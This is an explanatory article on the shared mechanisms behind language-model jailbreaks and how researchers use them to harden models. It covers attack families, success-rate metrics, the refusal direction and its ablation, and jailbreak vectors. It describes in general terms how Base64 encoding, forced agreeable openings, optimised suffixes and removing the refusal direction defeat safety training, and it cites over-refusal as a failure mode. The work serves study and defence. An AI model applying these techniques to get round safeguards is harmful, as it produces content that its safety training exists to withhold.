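# Shared weaknesses behind language model jailbreaks, and how they are used to harden models

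## What a jailbreak is and why safety training leaves gaps

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put their chat models through safety training, a round of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have kept finding ways around this training, such as inventing characters, switching languages or appending strings of gibberish. These tricks differ, but researchers suspect that many of them exploit the same few weaknesses in how a model recognises and refuses harmful requests. If that is right, a developer could block many attacks by repairing one weakness.

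Some leading models could still be jailbroken in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the security nonprofit FAR.AI needed less than $300 each to jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but could not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by the same method.

### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of many small predictions:

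P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

On this view, a refusal is just a sequence of tokens, usually an apology, that safety training has made likely after certain requests. The model's opening words also become part of its input, so they influence the rest of the response.

Between the text and the probabilities sit the layers, often several dozen of them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the sequence. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In each layer an attention block then brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block processes the result at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call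 this running total the residual stream, and they treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the update in one line:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output)ₗ + (feed-forward output)ₗ

Here hₗ is the vector for one token after layer l. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one score per vocabulary token. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

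P(next token | text so far) = softmax(W · norm(h))

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer. The residual stream, which each layer adds to, has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. This additive structure makes it reasonable to look for a direction, meaning a vector along which a concept such as harmfulness grows stronger or weaker. It also later let researchers identify a refusal direction and subtract it.

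### How safety training teaches refusal

A model trained only on web text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The Indian Express notes in a 2026 report on AI guardrails that such a model can explain how to buy illegal firearms online. Developers then train it on thousands of requests it should refuse, and hope it learns to recognise similar ones.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training for its reasoning models o1 and o3. In a supervised stage, the model learns to imitate examples that contain written reasoning about the safety policy followed by an answer. A second model removes examples with unsafe answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model then writes its own answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In refusal training, the score depends on whether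 the model was right to comply or refuse.

This makes refusal depend on how a request sounds. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical information about pyrotechnics in two wordings. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that was slightly more suggestive of bad intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the reward on the answer rather than the request. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a safe partial answer can score higher than a bare refusal. In OpenAI's own controlled comparison, this made the model safer on questions with both innocent and harmful uses, and left it about as safe as before on plainly malicious ones.

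Training a model too strongly towards refusal causes over-refusal, where it refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 family, describes testing for this with borderline prompts, including one that asks how to steal the spotlight from a friend. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on safety but be useless, so anyone who claims to have hardened a model should also report how often it refuses harmless requests.

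### The main families of attack

Surveys divide jailbreaks up in different ways. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, for instance, sort them largely by the technique that produces the attack. Six families come up again and again in research on defences:

- Optimised suffixes: a search program looks for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes a refusal unlikely when it follows a request.
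- Rewriting by another model: a second language model rephrases the request repeatedly until the target answers.
- Role-play: the user sets the request inside a fiction, or assigns the model a character without rules.
- Encoding or translation: the user puts the request into a cipher, an odd spelling or a language that safety training barely covered.
- Prefilled answers: the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there.
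- Multi-turn escalation: the user opens with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful one over several exchanges.

The families also differ in how much access the attacker needs. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can therefore inspect its activations too. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. An attacker with black-box access can only send messages and read the replies, which is enough for role-play and translation. The best-known suffix searches need white-box access to compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would shift the output.

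### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers compare attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. The definition in *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test suite, is

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply, y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and c is a classifier that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Everything hangs on c. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges from the research literature over the same 1,040 replies, which came from two older Meta models (a Llama 2 from 2023 and a Llama 3 from 2024) under a suffix attack. A human annotator counted successes on 4.2% and 5.0% of the requests. The judges' figures ran from 1.9% to 7.7%, and one commercial moderation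 tool flagged outright refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

The discrepancy can be far larger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, using three small open-weight models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored the attack at 96.0%, while a language model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was scored it at 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes were just the request translated back into English.

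More attempts also raise the chance of success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also asked Llama 2 fifty harmful questions a hundred times each without a jailbreak, and under the stricter judge, at least one attempt succeeded for half of the questions. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the figure may overstate the danger, but it suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing. Differences of a few percentage points between studies are best ignored. Large differences can persist when the judge changes. For example, all eight of Wan and colleagues' judges scored removal of the refusal direction 58 to 91 percentage points above the suffix attack.

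### Two proposed root causes

Most discussion of why jailbreaks work starts from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* traces the attacks to two faults in how developers train models, then tests new attacks designed around those faults.

The first fault is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose someone asks what tools they would need to cut down a stop sign, and adds that the reply must open with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Instruction training rewards the model for following this harmless instruction about style. Once the reply opens that way, a refusal would be a strange continuation, since refusals rarely follow warm agreement in web text. On GPT-4 in 2023, this kind of prompt obtained on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with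 6% when a plain greeting replaced the agreement and 3% with no attack. These percentages represent about seven, two and one requests, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Wei and colleagues call the second fault mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, the initial training on web-scale data, so a model acquires skills that its safety examples don't cover. For example, the same question about the stop sign can be written in Base64, a standard scheme for representing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned to follow instructions in Base64 during pretraining, but its safety examples probably contained none. When the reply also had to be in Base64, the attack worked on 34% of the requests. It worked on only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo because that weaker model was worse at handling Base64, and 91%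 of its replies were too confused to classify.

This account supports predictions that a list of tricks would not. Attacks that exploit both faults should beat simple ones, and they did. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the requests for GPT-4 and 81% for Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The account also implies that scale alone will not help. A larger model can decode more ciphers and formats, and safety training has to cover each of them. The conflict of objectives comes from the training target, so more data does not remove that trade-off. Wei and colleagues point to the objective behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, which explicitly penalised the model for drifting from its pretrained version while it was being trained to be safe. Finally, the account implies that a filter built on a weaker model cannot flag an encoded request if that model cannot decode it.

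However, this account covers only the models' outward behaviour. Wei and colleagues had only black-box access to GPT-4 and Claude, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. An attack designed around a hypothesis may succeed for some other reason. Their two categories also partly overlap. The Base64 attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 34% to 9% when only the request was encoded. They link the benefit of an encoded reply to the way a reply's opening affects refusal, which is also how the cheerful phrase works. Optimised suffixes are even harder to categorise. These gibberish strings are unlike anything in the safety data, but the account doesn't explain why one works and most others fail.

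The larger omission is what happens inside the model when a jailbreak succeeds, which Wei and colleagues left to future research. The model may fail to detect that a disguised request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. These failures would call for different repairs, but they look the same in a transcript of the conversation. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed as a prominent hypothesis, and the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returned to mismatched generalisation by testing whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed in combination.

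### The case for seeking shared causes

The obvious remedy is adversarial training. Developers ordinarily search for prompts that make the model fail, pair each one with the reply the model should have given, train on the pairs and repeat. This can leave the model vulnerable to attacks that nobody found. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of their other attacks succeeded. Claude also refused a harmless control question in the same role-play format, so the training had caused some over-refusal.

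No one can search every possible prompt, either. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of twenty tokens, and jailbreaks can also use stories, ciphers or long conversations.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for research proposals from the funder now named Coefficient Giving, asks for alternatives to adversarial training that improve a single model's worst-case behaviour. It states that adversarial training generalises poorly in language models and degrades their general capabilities, and that a thorough search for every input that triggers bad behaviour may eventually become infeasible. It prefers methods that never require a successful jailbreak prompt. Its examples include methods that search the model's activations, rather than its inputs, for states that trigger bad behaviour. The funder excludes proposals that rely on filters or monitors around the model,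 because these have flaws of their own and an attacker may learn to evade them.

A call for proposals explains why research is wanted, so its assessment of adversarial training is not strong evidence. Still, its reasoning is sound if different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. For example, if a role-play and a string of gibberish both succeed by weakening the same internal signal, a developer can train the model to hold up when that signal weakens, without having seen either prompt. If they succeed for unrelated reasons, this training will protect against one and miss the other, much as patching does. Researchers with white-box access can test which is true by examining the model's activations.

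## The refusal direction inside the model

Researchers usually look for a shared signal in a model's activations by comparing the activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. In 2024, this comparison revealed a direction in many open-weight chat models that seemed to control refusal almost by itself. Later studies found other directions that also control refusal, and researchers still disagree about how to count them.

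### Finding a direction by subtraction

Researchers call the method difference of means. It has five steps:

1. Collect a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones.
2. Run the model on each request and record the activation at one layer and one token. The token usually comes from the markers that chat software inserts between the user's request and the model's answer. By that point the model has processed the whole request and is about to write its first word.
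3. Average the activations within each set.
4. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.
5. Divide the result by its own length, which leaves a vector of length one.

In symbols, with H for the harmful requests, B for the harmless ones and h(p) for the activation on request p:

r = (1/|H|) Σ h(p) over p in H − (1/|B|) Σ h(p) over p in B

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The score of any new request is the component of its activation along this unit vector, r̂ · h(p).

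Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), so the unit direction is (1, 0), and a request's score is its first number. A harmful request at (3.8, 2) scores 3.8, close to the harmful average of 4. Someone rewrites it as a jailbreak, and its activation moves to (1.2, 2.1). It now scores 1.2, close to the harmless average of 1, although the request is as harmful as before. The second number, which might track the request's topic or length, hardly changes and doesn't affect the score.

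In a real model, the length of the activation vector varies between layers, so researchers often report cosine similarity, which divides the score by that length. A value of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Cosine similarity can also compare two directions.

### The 2024 result

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They computed the averages from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and used another 32 of each to choose among the resulting directions.

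Arditi and colleagues had to choose among directions because every combination of layer and token gives a different one. A model with 32 layers and five marker tokens yields 160 candidates. Each model opens nearly all its refusals with the same one or two tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot", so they used the probability P of those tokens to estimate the probability of refusing, which let them compare candidates with little compute. They measured the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which is above zero when a refusal is more likely than not.

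For each model, they picked the candidate direction whose removal lowered this measure most on harmful requests, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to push the measure's average above zero on harmless requests. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged, which they checked with KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The direction also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output may simply stand for the word "I", and removing it would block the usual apology without revealing anything about how the model comes to refuse. The chosen layers lay between about a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through each model.

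They then ran two causal tests on new requests.

The first was ablation, which removes the component of every activation along the direction:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

In the two-number example, (3.8, 2) becomes (0, 2). Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token while the models answered 100 harmful requests. The models refused nearly all of the requests without the intervention, but with it they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. A search for stock refusal phrases and a separate safety classifier both detected the change.

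For the other test, they added the full difference r to the activations at the layer where they had found it. In the example, this moves a harmless request from (1, 1) to (4, 1), the harmful average. The models began to refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The strength of this second effect varied by model. On the requests used for selection, adding the direction gave log-odds of refusal above 6 in both Gemma models, which means a near-certain refusal. In Llama 3 70B the log-odds were 0.126, or a probability of about 53%, so the direction only just qualified for that model.

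Arditi and colleagues also examined one optimised suffix on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ran 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the working suffix and with a random suffix of the same length. Activation along the refusal direction stayed strong with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the working one, much like the drop from 3.8 to 1.2 in the example. They traced part of the drop to eight attention heads, the units that make up the attention blocks. These heads normally drew on the harmful request and wrote strongly to the refusal direction, but with the working suffix they drew on the suffix instead. Arditi and colleagues claim only that this is a plausible mechanism for one suffix on one small model.

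### What the causal tests add to a correlation

Subtracting two averages always produces a direction, even if one set of prompts is about cats and the other about dogs. The harmful requests in these experiments concern topics such as break-ins and computer viruses, while the harmless ones ask for grammar exercises and holiday speeches, so the difference between them will contain topic and tone as well as anything to do with refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found this in a small Qwen model that declines questions it cannot answer. The raw difference of means reflected the question's topic and how current its subject was, while a trained classifier concentrated on the words that open a refusal.

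*ALTSTEER* (2026) chooses prompts more carefully, comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, so that harmful content appears on both sides and largely cancels. The usual direction instead contrasts refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between these two kinds of direction. They also built a direction by contrasting harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused with harmless ones it had answered, and its similarity to the usual direction was only about 0.1. If the usual direction tracked only refusal, that figure should have been much higher.

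Even a clean contrast shows only that a direction varies with refusal. The direction could be a by-product with no influence on the answer, in which case a defence that protected it would achieve nothing. Researchers can test this by ablating (removing) the direction. If the model then stops refusing, refusal depended on the direction in some way.

The direction might represent harm or danger rather than the decision to refuse. Later layers would then turn that signal into a refusal, and removing the direction would have the same result. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and call "refusal direction" a functional description. Later work found a separate harmfulness direction. Ablation also removes anything else that lies along the same direction, which is why the check on harmless requests was necessary.

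Adding the direction is enough to cause refusal under the conditions of the test. But the addition is as large as the whole gap between the two averages and applies to every token, so it may put the model into states that no real prompt produces. The yoga refusal shows that the direction can override the content of a request, but not that the model refuses real requests in the same way.

Neither test can show how many directions refusal depends on. If it needs two, removing either one will stop it. A researcher who removed only one would correctly report that it was necessary, but could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was the only one.

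### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for other refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used an optimiser, rather than subtracting averages, to search for vectors that pass both causal tests and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

The optimised directions had fewer side effects than those found by difference of means. Removing the difference-of-means direction from Gemma 2 9B cut its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised one cut it to 56.7. Across the models, the drop was 40% smaller on average. So some of what difference of means picks up is not needed to control refusal.

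The larger claim concerns what they call concept cones. A cone is the set of all directions that can be made by mixing a few basis vectors in non-negative amounts:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

The cone with basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, −1). Wollschläger and colleagues searched for cones in which every direction controls refusal, then checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and removing them one at a time. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions controlled refusal less well, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, going beyond four dimensions brought no further benefit.

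A cone on its own does not prove that refusal has several mechanisms. Its basis vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so removing one leaves an activation's component along another unchanged at that layer. But the next layer computes its output from the altered activation, so the removal can still affect the other components from there on. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-of-means one, and removing either weakened the other in later layers.

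They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. The search still found several refusal directions that nearly met this standard, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing each additional direction weakened refusal further, and removing four together weakened it more than removing the difference-of-means direction alone. This is the best evidence that the directions affect different parts of the process, since removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

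One reason for caution is that an optimiser can find vectors that work even if ordinary prompts never move the model along them. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that optimised suffixes could weaken one of the independent directions through the prompt alone, and succeeded on 36% of requests. A second reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that all the searches aimed at the same target answers, which the models had produced with the difference-of-means direction removed. The directions may therefore be different ways of producing one outcome that the original direction defined. Wollschläger and colleagues accept that their shared targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

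In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety training shifts activations in Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones that strengthen or weaken it. Some of the smaller directions were interpretable, including one for role-play and one for hypothetical stories.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a request is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. Joad and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B. Six categories concerned safety and content rules, two concerned things the model cannot do, two concerned unclear requests, and one came from a test set for over-refusal.

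On Gemma, the cosine similarities between directions from different categories were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Sampling error cannot explain this, because when Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from different prompts in the same category, the similarity was usually above 0.95.

The directions nevertheless did almost the same thing when added to the model. Joad and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unaltered model refused exactly half of each. They also measured how many refusals of harmful requests turned into answers when they removed each direction. Some of the results for Gemma were:

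| Source of the direction | Harmful requests: refusal rate after adding it | Harmless requests: refusal rate after adding it | Share of refusals lost after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Treating the model as a person | 100% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | not tested | not tested | 81.1% |

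The middle columns do little to distinguish the directions, because at this strength the model refuses nearly everything and any effective direction would give similar numbers. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings and report the same trade-off. Whichever direction they used, more refusals of harmful requests came with more refusals of harmless ones. The exception was on Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at their starting level of about 50%.

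The small losses in the last column, such as 1.8%, are hard to reconcile with other findings. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals in the safety categories, while 30% to 50% of refusals remained in the others. Arditi and colleagues had also found a safety direction whose removal was enough to suppress refusals in two of the same models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The small figures may depend on details of the test. The advantage of the mixed direction is more convincing because it appeared in all three models, with losses of 70% to 87%.

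The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. On Gemma, adding the direction for treating the model as a person produced refusals that all cited what an AI cannot do. Adding the direction for help with crimes produced mostly refusals on grounds of safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker on Llama, and each result is based on 25 prompts.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions had such similar effects. These separate networks re-express an activation as a short list of active features, many of which a person can interpret. A small core of features was active across the 11 categories, while many others, such as one for legal disclaimers, were specific to one or a few categories. Adding a blend of the ten features most associated with refusal again raised both refusal rates together. Random features had a much weaker effect.

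Two other studies from 2026 support the idea of a shared core with additions. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for topic by writing 213 groups of four prompts with the same subject and format. In each group, the model should refuse one prompt because it cannot know the answer and another for safety reasons. The other two prompts are nearly identical to these, but the model should answer them. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. This is higher than most of the figures from Joad and colleagues, perhaps because the matching removed differences in topic, though it also comes from the layer where the two directions were most similar. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals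 recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the safety direction contains more of the shared core.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to both cause and suppress refusal. For refusals that come from safety training, one was enough, and adding more brought little improvement. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. They then tested models that had been told to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing even five directions did not work for these refusals, as it had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B and made Qwen 2.5 3B incoherent. Removing the safety directions also did little to stop them. Because the study used only two small models, the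 exact number of dimensions is unreliable, but the contrast between the two kinds of refusal was large.

### How both pictures can be true

The claim that "refusal is controlled by a single direction" can mean that removing one direction is enough to stop refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed this for safety refusals, and Wang and colleagues found the same result two years later. The claim can also mean that no other direction has this effect. Arditi and colleagues did not test that, and Wollschläger and colleagues' results contradict it.

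Simple geometry explains much of what remains. Suppose two unit directions, u and v, have a cosine similarity of c. Adding α units of u raises the score along v by αc, but removing u from an activation that points along v lowers its score by only the fraction c². When c is 0.5, adding u raises the score half as much as adding v would, and doubling α makes up the difference. Removing u lowers the score by only a quarter, and a researcher can't strengthen this effect because u is already completely removed.

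Directions that overlap moderately will therefore look interchangeable when researchers add them but distinct when researchers remove them, which is roughly what Joad and colleagues found. The same reasoning explains why a mixture does better. If 11 directions all had a similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average would have a similarity of 0.74 with each, and removing it would remove 55% of each signal. Real models are not linear, so this is just a sketch, but it requires only that the directions share a component.

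*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found similar effects from vectors that developers sometimes add to change behaviour other than refusal. Whether such a vector made the model safer or less safe depended largely on its overlap with the refusal direction, and much less on its intended meaning.

### What a defence of one direction would miss

A developer could monitor the score along the difference-of-means direction, or train the model to keep that score high when a harmful request is disguised. If refusal depended only on this direction, every successful jailbreak would have to lower the score, and either defence would cover them all. If refusal depends on several directions, an attacker could weaken another without changing this one. The suffixes that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised against an independent direction suggest that this is possible. However, those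 suffixes may also have lowered the score along the difference-of-means direction, in which case a monitor would still have detected them.

Because refusal directions overlap, protecting one also partly protects its neighbours. A developer who tests the model only by removing the protected direction would miss the remaining weakness in the others. A fairer test would remove several directions, separately and together, including some that the developer did not use. A model trained to refuse with its refusal direction removed should be tested the same way, because it may have learned to rely on a second direction that an attacker can also suppress.

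*AlphaSteer* (2025) notes that strengthening the direction on every request, by adding a refusal vector to all inputs, is a poor alternative because it makes a model refuse harmless requests too. The results of Joad and colleagues suggest that choosing a different refusal direction would not help. Some methods add the vector only when the model's activations resemble those for harmful requests. This spares harmless requests, but it works only if the activations still reflect the harm after a jailbreak, and in the two-number example they no longer did.

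A developer could also try to make refusal depend on more directions. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that training a one-billion-parameter model on refusals with varied opening words spread the refusal signal over more dimensions and made removing any single direction less effective. An attacker would then have to suppress more directions, though the developer would also have more to monitor.

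## Whether different jailbreaks and different models fail in the same way

The refusal direction comes from comparing ordinary harmful requests with harmless ones, so it doesn't show on its own what a jailbreak does. To find out, researchers record a model's activations on the same request with and without a jailbreak, then try to reverse the difference. Within one model, very different jailbreaks share a large part of their effect, although the rest varies. The effects are less similar across models, and an attack that defeats two models may work differently in each.

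### Using one jailbreak's vector to stop the others

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) studied seven open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024. Two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B were easy to jailbreak, while three Llama models resisted most attacks. The study began with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and kept 12 to 14 types that worked on each of the four weaker models. These included role-play, poems, odd formatting instructions and optimised suffixes.

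For each type, they computed what they call a jailbreak vector. They recorded the activation at the last token of each request, in one of the middle layers, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference over 282 requests. In symbols, with D for the set of requests:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [h(jailbroken p) − h(p)] over p in D

Both versions ask for the same thing, so the topic of the request largely cancels out. The vector contains the average effect of the jailbreak, including side effects such as a longer prompt or a change of style.

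If two jailbreaks have a common effect, reversing one should also weaken the other. Ball and colleagues tested this by subtracting the vector of one type from the activations at every token while the model processed jailbreaks of all types. For each type they used up to 20 jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so the success rate before the intervention was 100%. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and included a random vector of that length as a control. These are the success rates that remained:

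| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors, average | Jailbreak vectors with harmfulness removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2.3% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2.4% | 40% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 2.5% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 14% | 35% |

The vector from almost any one jailbreak stopped almost all the others. The least effective vector came from a jailbreak that disguises the request as an encyclopaedia article or a similar distraction, and even with that vector, at most 14% of attacks still worked in the four weaker models. The vector from optimised suffixes stopped every attack in the three models where Ball and colleagues could build it, although those suffixes are gibberish and most of the other jailbreaks are readable English. The Llama results are weaker evidence because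 they cover only two or three types of jailbreak and 37 to 50 prompts per model.

The random vector also stopped between 15% and 43% of the attacks, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way. Ball and colleagues note that random vectors sometimes made the answers drift off topic, while jailbreak vectors usually produced a direct refusal. Subtracting jailbreak vectors also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna models and MPT, up to 5 in the Llama models, and 16 in Qwen, the model with the near-perfect result in the table.

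The jailbreak vectors were similar but far from identical, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. Ball and colleagues also used two control vectors, one built from a translation into Italian that did not work as a jailbreak and one that represents happiness. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, which suggests that the overlap is not due only to a general tendency of activations to point the same way.

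The two-number example shows how this moderate similarity can produce strong transfer. The jailbreak in that example moved a harmful request from (3.8, 2) to (1.2, 2.1), so its vector is (−2.6, 0.1). Suppose a second jailbreak moves the same request to (1.4, 6), a shift of (−2.4, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the first. Subtracting the first vector from the second jailbreak's activation gives (4, 5.9). The model refuses because the first number, which controls refusal, is back at the harmful average of 4, even though the second number is still far from its original value of 2.

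Successful transfer therefore shows that two jailbreaks share a component and that reversing it is enough to restore refusal, but the jailbreaks could differ in every other way.

Another limitation of the test is that an intervention that pushed the model towards refusing everything would also score well. Subtracting a jailbreak vector could have this effect, because in most of these models it is similar to adding a refusal direction, which makes models refuse harmless requests too. The MMLU results make complete collapse unlikely, but a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of over-refusal. Running the same subtraction on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would be more informative.

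### How much of the common component is harmfulness

Ball and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks were making requests look less harmful to the model. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with mostly the same words, and used the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets as a harmfulness vector. Activations rapidly became more similar to this vector towards the end of a harmful request, but were less similar at that point when the request came with a jailbreak. Every type of jailbreak reduced the similarity in Vicuna 13B, and the other models showed a similar pattern, though it was much weaker in MPT.

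However, the size of the drop did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. Asking for the answer as a poem caused one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33% of requests with Vicuna 13B. One role-play jailbreak caused a small drop in Qwen but succeeded on about 96% of requests. If jailbreaks worked only by lowering this signal, the most successful ones should generally have lowered it more.

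In a more direct test, shown in the last column of the table, Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the experiment. In Vicuna 13B, the success rate rose from 2.3% to 48%, compared with 66% for a random vector, so most of the protective effect had come from that component. Measured against the random control, the reduced vector kept about 28% of the original effect in Vicuna 13B, 52% in Qwen and 97% in MPT. Jailbreaks of MPT evidently share something that has little to do with this harmfulness vector. The figures for the two smaller Llama models, including their standard deviations, are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

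Removing the harmfulness component only slightly reduced the similarity between jailbreak vectors, so they must overlap in other ways too. Some of that overlap may be incidental, since most jailbreaks add instructions and make the prompt longer. Some may also be harm-related information that a single difference of means fails to capture, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge.

The "harmfulness" vector may also capture refusal, because adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless questions, just as adding the refusal direction does. A drop along this vector could therefore mean either that the model no longer detects the harm or that it detects the harm but has a weaker refusal signal. Ball and colleagues also tried a version of the vector averaged over every token of the request, to capture more than the decision to refuse. The drops were smaller with this version in every model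 except MPT.

### Restoring the refusal signal

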